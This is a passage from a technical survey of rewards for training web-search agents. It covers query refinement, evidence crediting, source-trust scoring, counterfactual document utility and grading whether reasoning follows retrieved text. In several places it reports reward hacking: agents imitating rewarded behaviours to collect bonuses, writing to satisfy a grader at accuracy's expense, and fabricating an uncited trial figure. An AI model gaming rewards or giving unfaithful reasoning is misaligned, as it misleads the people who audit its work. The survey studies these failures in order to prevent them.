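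An entity is recovered if only the rewritten queries find it, lost if only the originals do, preserved if both do, and missed if neither does. Suppose a step should find Linda Lingle and the Republican Party, and the original query finds neither. A rewrite that finds only Lingle earns (1.0 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4, with 1.0 for the recovered entity and −0.2 for the missed one. If the original had found only Lingle and the rewrite found neither, the reward would be (−0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = −0.5.

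The reward drops to −1 if it is already negative and at least half of the rewritten queries return nothing, or if the rewrite is empty or unreadable. The condition on queries that return nothing matters because the refiner may use exact-phrase quotes and limit searches to particular websites, which can easily leave a search with no results.

With QREF, WebSailor's accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions, rose from 10.82% to 17.61% when a filter removed irrelevant results, and to 12.88% without the filter. Vague batches of queries became 95% less common, and the average overlap between queries in the same batch fell from 0.41 to 0.29.

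Chen and colleagues instruct the refiner to make each query understandable on its own, which should help anyone reading the path. But the agent writes the think block before the refiner rewrites the query, so the think block explains a query that the search engine may never have received. A reader needs to see both the original query and the refined one. Chen and colleagues also instruct the refiner not to add outside knowledge, but the reward does not enforce this. If the refiner adds Lingle's name from outside knowledge, the results will mention her and the reward will go up.

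### Crediting each piece of evidence once

An agent can collect credit for the same evidence repeatedly if each query earns a reward for all the evidence in its results. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a first-exposure rule, which credits a piece of evidence only to the turn that first retrieves it.

The rule needs a list of the evidence to look for. Developers often generate training questions by linking a chain of facts and then replacing the names with vague descriptions. One such question asks for the academic journal behind a chain of clues about a tour, a film and a writer. The facts behind it become separate claims, such as "The Carpe Diem Tour concluded in 2012". After each attempt, a language model finds the earliest retrieved passage that explicitly supports each claim, ignoring anything the agent inferred for itself. The reward for turn t, on a question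 with K claims, is:

r(t) = (claims first supported at turn t) / K

Suppose a question has two claims. The first query's results support claim 1, the second query's support claims 1 and 2, and the third query's support neither.

| Query | Claims its results support | Credit with the first-exposure rule | Credit without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
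| Third | none | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Without the rule, the second query seems twice as valuable as the first, although each added one new claim. The agent could also send the second query again and earn another 1.0 each time. With the rule, the total can never exceed 1.0. (Redundant searching is also a problem with information-gain rewards, which pay for making the right answer seem more likely.)

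Luo and colleagues then add the rewards of later turns to each turn's own reward, reducing them by 5% for every turn of delay. The first query's total is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.975, so it gets some credit for preparing the second. The program calculates an advantage by comparing this total with those of other attempts at points where they had already found the same claims. If there are too few such points, it uses points with the same number of claims, and if there are still too few, it uses all steps on the question. It then adds half of this advantage to the advantage for the final answer.

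A slightly earlier method, *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), applies the rule to documents. It considers only the documents cited in the final answer and credits each one to the turn where it first appeared, even if the agent opened it later. The researchers chose to credit finding a document rather than reading it because many queries return no supporting document. Even in successful attempts, 83.5% of steps produced no target evidence.

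Suppose the second query in the example returns a new document that also supports claim 1, and the answer cites both documents. STAMP splits the credit for claim 1 between the first and second queries, while EG-GRPO gives it all to the first, so an agent trained with EG-GRPO earns nothing for confirming a claim in a second source. Neither method gives credit for looking for evidence against a claim. Even if the third query in the example was a careful search for contradictions, which an auditor would want to see, it would get the same credit as a useless query.

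EG-GRPO nevertheless improved the search itself. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with it scored about five points higher on average across five benchmarks than the same agent trained with ordinary GRPO. The largest gain was on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, where accuracy rose from 34.8% to 45.9%. During training, the GRPO agent sharply reduced its searching, and the share of claims it found did not steadily improve. The EG-GRPO agent reduced its searching more gradually and found a growing share of the claims. Giving the step advantage full weight instead of half lowered the GAIA score to 37.2%. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to too much emphasis on collecting evidence.

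Before developing the method, they measured the share of claims that agents found on 320 training questions. The median was 41.97% in attempts with a right answer and 26.29% in attempts with a wrong one. Even a typical right answer came with less than half of the evidence that the question was built to require. The agents may have found another route to the answer, inferred missing facts or remembered them, but the measure cannot distinguish between these explanations. The model that matches claims to passages also makes some mistakes, though in 91% of 67 cases it agreed with human reviewers on whether the evidence supported a claim.

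### Finding the key document

These rewards are based on the assumption that an agent that finds the right evidence will usually answer correctly. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, using six agents and 830 difficult questions. All six agents used the same search engine and the same collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, human annotators had marked the documents that were enough to derive the answer.

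On 366 questions, some agents retrieved at least one of these key documents and others did not. The agents that retrieved one or more answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Because both figures come from the same questions, differences in question difficulty cannot explain the gap, but the agents' general ability may still account for some of it. When Liu and colleagues adjusted for how much key evidence each agent found, the stronger agents' advantage over the weakest one shrank by 56–60%.

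The 2.2% also suggests that these agents could rarely answer such questions from memory alone. Memory may still have helped the search, because an agent can guess the answer and then search for it by name, which would also retrieve the key document. A later test of recorded paths examines this habit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate skill at writing queries from queries informed by prior knowledge.

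Agents that searched more were not more accurate. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, got 74.1% of questions right with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b got 38.0% right with a median of 33. Depending on the agent, between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches found no new evidence, counting any pages opened afterwards. Agents found most of their evidence early, and wrong attempts were about two to three times as long as right ones. Liu and colleagues think agents keep searching mainly because they have not found what they need, so a reward that only penalised extra searches would not address the underlying problem.

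Near-identical consecutive queries were rare, making up 5.0% of gpt-oss-120b's moves from one query to the next and no more than 1.5% of any other agent's. On the same question, attempts with more repetition were less likely to find a key document. But once Liu and colleagues accounted for the evidence found, repetition no longer predicted whether the answer was right. The agent that most often tried a completely new angle was among the best, so doing this was not a sign of poor search. These results support rewarding queries for what they find rather than for how varied they look.

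### What a reader gains

Shorter paths with fewer repeated queries take less time to read. In one comparison, HiPRAG reduced the average number of searches per question from 2.45 to 1.75. More specific queries also make it easier to see what the agent was looking for, as with "actor" in the search for Kevin McCarthy. But no one was asked to follow the paths in these studies, so the benefit to readers is plausible but unmeasured.

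Orderly queries can also make a wrong path more convincing. In one case that Liu and colleagues describe, agents had to identify a state from several clues and name its state bird. One clue said that the state bordered a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1, which almost never repeated a query in the study, took this to mean that the state could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the remaining clues and answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 checked one American state after another and correctly answered with Idaho's mountain bluebird. Its path would be more tedious to read, but it considered the alternatives that GLM 5.1 missed.

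A reader also wants to know why the agent sent each query, but most of these rewards do not check the reason it gives. The recall reward, QREF, EG-GRPO and STAMP are based on what the searches returned. SmartSearch's grader is given the reasoning, but it judges whether the query's aim was necessary, not whether the aim stated in the think block was the real one. VERITAS, another training method, measures whether the reasoning agrees with the query that follows. Even agreement would not show that the stated reason was the real one, since an agent can write a suitable reason for a query it would have sent anyway.

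The Hawaii agent that can already name the governor and her party would therefore score well with most of these graders. Only HiPRAG would penalize its searches, because the model could have answered both queries without searching.

Most of these rewards also depend on someone knowing the answer, or the evidence for it, before training begins:

| Reward | What training requires in advance |
|---|---|
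| HiPRAG's step checks | no reference for the checks, but a reference answer to unlock the bonus |
| SmartSearch's novelty score | nothing |
| SmartSearch's usefulness score | a reference answer |
| DeSA's recall reward | a reference answer |
| QREF | the entities each step should find |
| EG-GRPO | a list of evidence claims |
| STAMP | a graph of entities and the relations between them |

Developers can easily produce these references for generated questions, because they choose the facts before writing the question. The agents don't need the references after training, and several of the methods also improved results on benchmarks not used in training. But those benchmarks have short, definite answers. Someone who asks an agent why a city's rents have risen has no reference answer to give it, and no complete list of the claims it should find. An agent scored against a list written in advance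 would also get no credit for relevant evidence that the list's writer had not anticipated. Of the scores in the table, only SmartSearch's novelty check and HiPRAG's step checks could run on such a question without new annotations, and the novelty check doesn't measure whether a new document is worth reading.

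## Rewards for choosing sources

Most query rewards don't depend on who published the text that a search returns. EG-GRPO, for example, credits a passage that supports a claim whether it comes from a statistics office or an anonymous blog. A reward for choosing sources can measure how trustworthy a source is, or how much it helped the agent reach its answer. An untrustworthy forum post can still help if it gives the agent the name it needs to search an official register.

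### How developers score trust

The simplest way to score a source's trustworthiness is to look up its publisher's reputation. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, though to evaluate assistants rather than train them. They asked four assistants about 100 claims and checked the cited websites against Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates publishers. Their credibility rate, the share of rated citations that go to credible sites, ranged from 71.4% for GPT-5 to 86.3% for Perplexity.

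The credibility rate leaves out sites without a rating. If a developer used it as a reward, an agent that cited one reputable newspaper and nine unrated sites would get a perfect score. Each rating also covers a whole site, so careful and careless articles on the same site get the same rating.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, reward the agent for narrowing its searches. Their agent, WebFilter, uses Google and has instructions to prefer trusted sites such as Wikipedia. It can use search operators such as "site:", which limits a search to one website. The reward is:

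R = −1 if the format is invalid

R = 0.4 × C + 0.2 × H + 0.4 × F1 if the format is valid and this sum is above 0

R = 0.1 if the sum is 0 but at least one query contains an operator

R = 0 otherwise

C is 1 if a judge model finds the answer correct, and H is 1 if it finds that the operators improved the results. F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer.

A program awards the 0.1 bonus by matching patterns in the query, so a search limited to a conspiracy site also earns it. The bonus also has more effect than its size suggests. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question score 0 on the sum before the bonus, and four of them contain an operator. GRPO then gives those four an advantage of +1.73, the same advantage that one right answer among four attempts gets from an outcome reward.

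With the operator bonus, the share of queries containing operators rose from under 10% to over 75%. Average accuracy across six question sets rose from 59.4% to 61.4%, and adding the judge's assessment of the operators raised it to 64.1%. Dai and colleagues did not measure whether the agent's sources became more credible, but the operators make its choice of sources visible. For example, the agent added "site:imdb.com" to a query about film release dates.

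A judge can instead look at how the answer uses its sources. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 right answers from a commercial search assistant. In 33.2% of them, the citations looked like independent support but traced back to the same original evidence, as when several websites reprint one report. They trained a 4-billion-parameter grader to ask a fixed series of questions about an answer:

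1. Does a central claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Are those sources independent?
4. If the sources disagree, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer describe the agreement or disagreement accurately?
6. If they disagree, does the answer weigh authority, date and consistency properly?

The grader stops at the first failure and uses that question's number as the label. An answer that passes every applicable question gets the label 7. The reward is (label − 1) / 6.

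The order of the questions can favor obscure sources over an official one. An answer that cites only the official statistics office fails the second question and earns 1/6, while an answer that cites two obscure but independent websites can earn 1, because the grader checks authority only when sources disagree.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model on this reward alone and had a different model judge the results on 512 questions. The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The search results were fixed in advance, so the model learned to make better use of the sources it had, not to find better ones.

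Rewarding an agent for discussing credibility has worked less well. In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) added 0.1 to the reward for each of four behaviours that appeared in a path, including assessing the authority of sources. The share of paths with that behaviour rose from 18.1% to 50.8%, but the agent scored only 7.8% on GAIA, compared with 16.3% after ordinary training. The researchers think the agent imitated the behaviours superficially to collect the bonus. Because the experiment rewarded all four behaviours at once, it does not show the effect of rewarding source assessment alone.

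### The preferences models already have

Models favour some sources even without a reward for doing so. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. They first recorded how likely the model was to choose each answer when neither table had a source. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the change:

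Preference = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without sources

If attributing answer A to a government agency and answer B to a social media user raises A's probability from 50% to 62%, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Most models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last.

Repetition could overturn this ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's table. The second copy added no new source, but it shifted the preference by 30 points on average. When the researchers instead named two social media users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's table. Repeated text affected the models more than the number of sources did, which matters on the web because many sites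 copy one another.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned one small model to give the same answers with and without the repeated table. Combining this training with an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference.

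These models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and the sources were fictional, so the effects may differ in size for search agents. Schuster and colleagues also argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context, since outside interests can capture institutions and individuals sometimes know better. A reward that always favours official sources would not account for such cases.

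### When a trust label changes the verdict

Some fact-checking systems show the model a trust label beside each piece of evidence. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) studied how models use these labels. Each model received a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its website and a label of HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN. The labels came from a manual list of about 150 websites, then Media Bias/Fact Check, then rules for government and university addresses.

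The model had to classify the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or being insufficient. It also had to output its confidence and whether it needed to search further, although the system did not carry out that search. Su and colleagues propose that the evidence text should determine the verdict and that the labels should affect only the confidence and the request to search.

Their test, TrustSwap, exchanges HIGH and LOW labels and leaves everything else unchanged. It covers 1,584 claims from three datasets. The main measure is:

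Flip rate = confident pairs in which the verdict changed / all confident pairs

A pair is the model's outputs before and after the swap, and it counts as confident if either output has confidence of at least 0.7. In one pair, the claim was that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members. Two passages from the agency's website gave the figures 5,396 and 5,872. With HIGH labels, the model said with 0.95 confidence that the evidence supported the claim. With LOW labels, it said the evidence was insufficient, lowered its confidence to between 0.3 and 0.5, and asked for another search. By the researchers' standard, the model was right to lower its confidence and ask for another search, but wrong to change its verdict.

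The table gives results for the largest dataset, with a prompt that explains the labels without telling the model how to use them. Reversals are switches between "supports" and "refutes". The last two columns are in percentage points and cover claims for which the swap lowered trust.

| Model | Flip rate | Reversals | Change in confidence | Change in requests to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | −6.6 | +6.2 |
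| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 8.9% | 1.9% | −7.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | −11.0 | +11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 2.6% | −12.4 | +17.3 |
| Veri-R1, an existing trained fact-checker | 20.3% | 2.6% | −14.3 | +17.6 |

Confidence and requests to search moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons across all datasets and prompts. But the labels also changed verdicts, by as much as 50% for Veri-R1 in one setting. Su and colleagues call this a shortcut, because the model relies on the label when it should rely on the text. Telling the models not to do this increased the effect on verdicts in 14 of 15 cases. Most of that increase came from verdicts of insufficient evidence, probably because the same prompt advised against a firm verdict when only low-trust sources were available.

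Arguably, a fact-checker should withhold a verdict when its sources turn out to be unreliable. By that standard only reversals are errors, and reinforcement learning improved the 8-billion-parameter model, reducing its reversals from 4.2% to 2.6%. In the trained 4-billion-parameter model, 74% of reversals occurred when the swap lowered every HIGH label and there were no LOW labels to raise. These are harder to defend, because having less trust in all the labelled sources is a reason to doubt the original verdict but doesn't support the opposite one.

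The training reward scored the format, the verdict and the cited evidence, but had no term for trust. The models may still have learned to use the labels from the training data, because every training claim with a LOW source was false. But that would not obviously explain why the larger model withheld more verdicts.

Su and colleagues first tried to fix the shortcut with extra rewards. One version rewarded the model for matching its confidence and search requests to the trust labels, for being confident only when it was right, and for agreeing with an entailment check. This version looked promising in a single training run, but over five runs it did not reduce the flip rate. A reward for giving the same correct verdict before and after the swap did not reduce the flip rate either.

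Changing the training data worked better. In trust-swap augmentation, the model trains on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with them swapped, while the correct verdict stays the same. GRPO compares the attempts at each version separately. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the flip rate fell from 8.9% to 7.8%, with no loss of accuracy and no significant change in how confidence and search requests responded to the labels. The flip rate also fell in tests that removed all the labels, a change the model had not seen in training.

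The improvement is small and came from fewer switches to or from "insufficient", while reversals stayed at 1.9%. Another 29 claims, whose verdicts had flipped in at least four of five ordinary training runs, continued to flip. The method had no detectable effect on the flip rate with the 8-billion-parameter model. Training used only 311 claims and 25 steps, so a longer run might do more.

A reader could easily miss the shortcut, because such a model's verdict, the evidence it used and its one-sentence reason may all look sensible even when a different label would have changed the verdict.

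### How much a document helped

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, whose agent answered the question about Hawaii's governor, compared two ways to measure a document's usefulness. The first, static utility, is the usual one. A model answers the question with only that document, and again with no document:

Static utility = F1 of the answer with the document − F1 of the answer without it

The second, counterfactual trajectory utility, asks what would have happened if the agent had not seen the document. The researchers deleted the document from the agent's results, let the agent continue from that point, and measured three changes:

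- Answer: F1 in the original run minus F1 in the replay.
- Next query: how well the original next query ranked the relevant documents, minus the same score in the replay.
- Effort: the number of turns in the replay minus the number in the original run.

They rescaled each change to run from 0 to 1 and added the three results. The first two changes can range from −1 to 1, so no change becomes 0.5. Effort ranged from −2 to 3, so no change becomes 0.4. A document with no effect therefore scores 1.4, and a higher score means the document helped.

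Suppose deleting the passage about Linda Lingle made the final answer wrong, lowered the next query's score by 0.5 and added a turn. The three values would be 1, 0.75 and 0.6, for a total of 2.35. The passage's static utility could still be 0, because it does not mention her party.

The agent, based on a 7-billion-parameter model, answered 1,000 HotpotQA questions with up to four searches each. Excluding single-turn runs, the researchers deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, which gave 23,322 observations. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.026, so static utility was nearly useless for identifying which documents had helped the agent.

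| | Helped the agent (above 1.4) | Did not help the agent (1.4 or below) |
|---|---|---|
| Static utility above 0 | 262 (1.12%) | 508 (2.18%) |
| Static utility 0 or below | 8,331 (35.72%) | 14,221 (60.98%) |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the term "bridge evidence" for the 8,331 documents that looked useless but helped the agent. About 34% of the documents that looked useful helped the agent, compared with 37% of those that looked useless.

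The paper warns against treating the 35.72% as a separate finding. Only 3.30% of documents had a static utility above 0, so nearly any document that helped the agent had to count as bridge evidence. If the two measures were independent, the share would be 35.63%. The model used for the static measure was also very weak, with an average F1 of 0.017 even when it had the document. A low static score may therefore mean only that this model failed both with and without the document.

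A check of this result replaced static utility with the scores that search systems use to rank documents. By this measure, 27.14% of documents were useful and 27.16% were bridge evidence. The correlation was still close to zero. However, the check excluded the 58.84% of observations in which the two ranking scores did not give the same clear result.

The counterfactual measure is noisy, because deleting any passage changes the text the agent reads, which can change its next query by chance. On average, deleting a document slightly improved the final answer, so some of the documents above 1.4 may have scored well by luck. This noise also weakens correlations, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger than −0.026.

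Separate evidence suggests how bridge documents might work. Names found mainly in relevant documents appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant ones. The researchers could not confirm that these names came mainly from bridge documents.

### What a relevance reward can miss

If a reward scored each search by the static utility of its results, the search that found Lingle's name could earn nothing. Training would then discourage that search if comparable searches scored higher, unless the reward for the right answer made up for it. The same reward could also give full credit to a later passage that repeated a fact the agent already knew. DeSA's recall reward partly avoids undervaluing the first search, because that search shares the credit when a later one finds the answer.

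In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of reward in training. One credited the first search whose results contained the final answer. The other credited searches that found passages answering any of the smaller questions along the way. The researchers knew which passages were necessary because they had built the training questions from linked facts.

Both rewards raised average F1 over seven question sets, from 51.25 with an outcome reward alone to 53.51 with credit for finding the answer and 54.34 with credit for all the necessary passages. The gap between the two rewards was larger on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that need several facts, where the three scores were 57.30, 59.26 and 62.82. Crediting only obviously relevant text therefore helped the agent overall, but less than crediting all the necessary passages.

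The agent that received credit for all the passages found 31.97% of the necessary evidence, compared with 27.51% for the agent given only the outcome reward. But when the two agents had found the same share of the evidence, the first did not consistently answer better. Huang and colleagues conclude that the added reward mainly helped the agent find evidence, with less sign that it helped the agent use it.

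Rewarding counterfactual utility directly would take a lot of compute. An agent that makes four searches and reads ten passages each time would need up to 40 replays for one attempt, and GRPO samples several attempts per question. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest using the names that appear mainly in relevant documents as a signal that takes less compute. But they identified the relevant documents from HotpotQA's annotations, which a developer would not have for an ordinary question.

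*IG-Search* (2026) describes a comparison that takes less compute, replacing the documents a search returned with random ones. Agents trained this way averaged 0.430 on exact match, compared with 0.414 when the replacements were low-ranked results for the same query and 0.403 when the documents were removed without replacement. The researchers attribute the lowest score to the shorter text, which distorts the comparison. Deleting a single passage, as in the Hawaii study, also shortens the text, but by much less.

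## Evidence use judged by reading the path

Better queries and sources help only if the agent uses the results. In one case, Search-R1 had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. Its first search returned a passage about the banker Walter Sachs that named Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as his parents. The agent then wrote that the results contained no information about her husband, sent the same query again and answered "partner", which was the position of her son Walter.

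A grader can catch this kind of mistake by checking a think block against the passages the agent has just retrieved, or a claim in the final answer against the source it cites. The grader may be a small entailment model or a language model with written instructions. This check needs no reference answer, so it could also work on open questions, unlike most query rewards. Developers usually combine it with a reward for the right answer.

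### Comparing each block with the one before

Xu and colleagues report the Louisa Goldman case in *Beyond Correctness* and propose a training method, VERITAS, to prevent such mistakes. They define three kinds of faithfulness:

| Kind | What it requires | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Think-search | The query follows from the think block before it | 0 |
| Information-think | The think block makes proper use of the results before it | 0.05 |
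| Think-answer | The last think block supports the final answer | 0.02 |

Search-R1 failed on information-think faithfulness in the Goldman case. In another case, it failed on think-answer faithfulness because its last think block gave the genre as "parapsychology" but its answer was "reality television". All three kinds of faithfulness are judged by comparing one written text with another, so none of them tests causal faithfulness.

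The reward is:

R = A + 0.05 × information-think + 0.02 × think-answer

A is Search-R1's exact-match reward. A program checks think-answer faithfulness by testing whether the answer's text appears in the last think block. With full marks for the path, a right answer receives 1.07 and a wrong one only 0.07.

Xu and colleagues gave think-search faithfulness no weight because, they write, every agent they tested already scored high on it. Search-R1 did score 0.935 on Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple questions, but the 7-billion-parameter version of DeSA, which was trained first on a recall reward, scored 0.256 on HotpotQA. The recall reward produced cleaner queries, but a reader could seldom see in DeSA's path what the agent took from the results. Its information-think score on HotpotQA was 0.160, compared with 0.564 for Search-R1, although the two agents answered similar shares of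 the questions correctly (42.4% and 43.3%).

Judging every think block with a large model would make training slow and expensive. Xu and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 samples from Search-R1's paths, and used most of them to train a 14-billion-parameter model to predict Claude's labels. One of the researchers labelled 100 samples by hand. The trained model agreed with 91 of these labels and Claude with 85.

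During the first pass through the training data, the reward depends only on the answer. The weights on the step rewards then rise steadily over the next half pass and stay at their full values. Xu and colleagues added this delay because agents that received the step rewards from the beginning explored less and learned to satisfy the grader at the expense of accuracy.

In the revised version of the study, which Xu and colleagues published in May 2026, the averages over seven question sets were:

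| Training | Information-think faithfulness | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.608 | 0.431 |
| VERITAS with the information-think reward, delayed | 0.697 | 0.447 |
| The same reward from the start | 0.766 | 0.433 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 0.363 | 0.436 |

The agent with the highest faithfulness score was hardly more accurate than Search-R1. Accuracy also fell when either reward's weight went above 0.05. Adding the think-answer reward to the information-think reward brought no further gain. It did not even noticeably raise think-answer faithfulness, which the information-think reward alone had already increased from 0.808 to 0.869.

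Xu and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning made the agent more accurate, but the results for the separate question sets don't fit this explanation well. On Natural Questions, faithfulness rose from 0.762 to 0.933, but exact match rose only from 0.482 to 0.486. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, faithfulness barely changed (0.349 to 0.354), while exact match rose from 0.381 to 0.423, the largest gain on any set. The improvement in accuracy is probably real, since three further training runs averaged between 0.442 and 0.446, but it may have come from something other than what the grader measured.

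The last row of the table is a version of Search-R1 that was also rewarded for using the tags correctly. It was slightly more accurate than the original, but its think-answer faithfulness fell from 0.808 to 0.150. The agent often searched again without discussing the results it had just received, and it tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer. Anyone tracking only accuracy and valid formatting would have seen an improvement, even though the path had become nearly useless as an explanation.

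### The same grader in training and evaluation

The same 14-billion-parameter grader produced both the training reward and the scores that rose from 0.608 to 0.697. Its scores should therefore rise whether the agent reads more carefully or only writes in a way that the grader accepts. Xu and colleagues point out that they used a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the agents they examined before developing VERITAS. That judge did not score the agents trained with VERITAS, so nobody has shown that an independent judge would give them similarly improved scores.

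The grader's agreement with human labels does not settle this, because those labels were for Search-R1's paths and training changes how an agent writes. The format variant shows that this problem can occur. On Natural Questions, the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict on 88.0% of samples from the ordinary Search-R1, but on only 73.2% of samples from the variant. The grader scored the variant 0.339, while Claude scored it 0.241. The drop in agreement was smaller on HotpotQA, and agreement on DeSA's paths stayed high, so the grader does not fail on every unfamiliar agent.

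The grader's instructions are also less strict than the definition. Xu and colleagues define information-think faithfulness as a valid summary, synthesis or deduction from the retrieved text, but the grader is prompted to check only whether the reasoning "considers" that text. Suppose the Hawaii agent wrote that the passage was about Linda Lingle's time in office, then stated her party from memory. A grader following the prompt could reasonably accept this, because the agent did consider the passage.

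### Checking each claim against its citation

A stricter check takes the agent's claims one at a time. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, train a medical search agent to finish with a short evidence summary, in which every sentence must cite the numbered search result that supports it, followed by its answer. A small entailment model then scores each claim:

Claim score = highest entailment probability among the results the claim cites, or 0 if it cites none

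F = mean claim score, if every claim scores above 0.7

F = −0.5, if any claim scores 0.7 or less

The complete reward is:

R = A × G + 0.5 × F + 0.2 × V − 0.1 × C

A is 1 for a right answer. G, the gate, is 1 if F is positive and 0 otherwise. V is the share of searches whose results were relevant to the query, and C is the number of searches divided by 8, capped at 1. The C term discourages an agent from collecting many results and citing a lot of them for each claim in case one passes.

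Suppose an agent makes three relevant searches, answers correctly and writes three claims that each score 0.9. It earns 1 + 0.45 + 0.2 − 0.04, or about 1.61. If one claim scores only 0.6, the gate closes and F becomes −0.5, so the same correct answer earns about −0.09. A wrong answer with three well-supported claims earns about 0.61, so the agent does better with a wrong answer it can support than with a correct one it can't fully support. The reward is deliberately designed this way for medicine, where a doctor has to check the reasons before acting on the answer.

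The rule treats each cited result separately, which can penalise reasonable inferences. In the Hawaii example, one passage says that Lingle was governor and another gives her party. If neither contains both facts, the claim "the sixth governor was a Republican" fails, even though the two passages together establish it. The agent would have to write two claims, which would also make the summary easier to audit. In *Thomson* (2026), which describes the training of a model that writes research reports, a grader first checks a claim against the citations in the same paragraph. A second judge then decides whether claims that have already passed, alone or together, imply it, so the sentence about the governor could pass.

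Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate well-supported example paths, then continued with reinforcement learning, using different rewards. Their main measure, the fabrication rate, is the share of claims that have no citation or whose cited results do not support them. Evidence completeness measures how well the agent's claims match a list that physicians wrote for each question, so an agent can't do well by making only one or two safe claims.

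| Training | Fabrication rate | Evidence completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 16.5% | 65.1 | 69.6% |
| Outcome-only reinforcement learning | 31.8% | 58.7 | 74.6% |
| Full reward | 4.7% | 82.6 | 75.1% |
| Full reward without the gate | 12.8% | 74.2 | 75.0% |
| Full reward without the gate or claim scores | 28.5% | 61.3 | 74.8% |

Outcome-only training made the agent more accurate but its evidence worse. Chen and colleagues also found this pattern with a 14-billion-parameter model, whose fabrication rate was 15.2% after supervised training, 30.5% after outcome-only training and 4.3% with the full reward. They suspect that the decline in evidence quality is worst where a model already knows much of the subject and can answer without reading. Khan and Bhuyan had found no such decline in the three search agents they tested, so it does not always happen.

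The claim scores removed most of the fabrication, and the gate then removed more than half of what remained. Without the gate, a correct answer earned full credit for accuracy even if the agent made an unsupported claim. Accuracy hardly changed when either was added, which suggests that the agent could already support its claims but had no incentive to.

In one pair of published paths, the agents had to choose a first treatment for a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. Both gave the right answer, metformin with empagliflozin. The outcome-only agent retrieved one guideline and then added, without a citation, that empagliflozin's class of drugs had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The true figure was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The agent with the full reward searched for the trial, found both figures and correctly reported the 38%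 reduction in deaths.

The word "fabrication" can mislead here, because the measure includes true claims that have no citation. The measure also does not separate missing citations from misleading ones. A doctor can see at once that the 38% claim has no source, but if it cited a source that did not support it, the doctor would have to open that source to find out.

The evaluation avoids the main weakness of VERITAS because its judge, GPT-5.5, had no part in the training reward. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave similar fabrication rates of 32.5% for the outcome-only agent and 5.2% for the full one. Two physicians also reviewed 300 cited claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them. The claims they disagreed on often needed a small medical inference. For instance, an agent might read a label that advises against a drug below a certain level of kidney function and conclude that a patient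 well above that level needs no change in dose. The physicians tended to accept such inferences, while GPT-5.5 was stricter. Physicians who did not know which agent had written an answer also rated the full agent's use of evidence higher, at 4.32 out of 5 compared with 2.87.

### Requiring evidence for every part of the question

MedAgent-R1's reward checks the claims an agent makes, but not whether they cover the whole question. In the Hawaii example, an agent could support the governor's name and party but never mention the bills on global warming. CaRR (citation-aware rubric rewards), the method in *Chaining the Evidence*, is meant to check for such omissions.

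Before training, a language model breaks each question into simple statements and replaces the unknown names with placeholders. The Hawaii question would give something like:

1. Person X was the sixth governor of Hawaii.
2. Person X passed bills to help with global warming.
3. Person X belonged to party Y.

After an attempt, a judge model and a program score the agent's final response in three steps. In the first, entity identification, the judge looks for the name the response gives for each placeholder, here Linda Lingle and the Republican Party, and drops any statement that still has a placeholder without a name. The names do not have to match the ones used to create the question.

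The second step is the citation check. The program collects the text the agent saw from the pages it cites, up to 20 pages, and the judge decides whether that text fully supports each completed statement. If the Hawaii agent cites its two passages, statements 1 and 3 pass and statement 2 fails.

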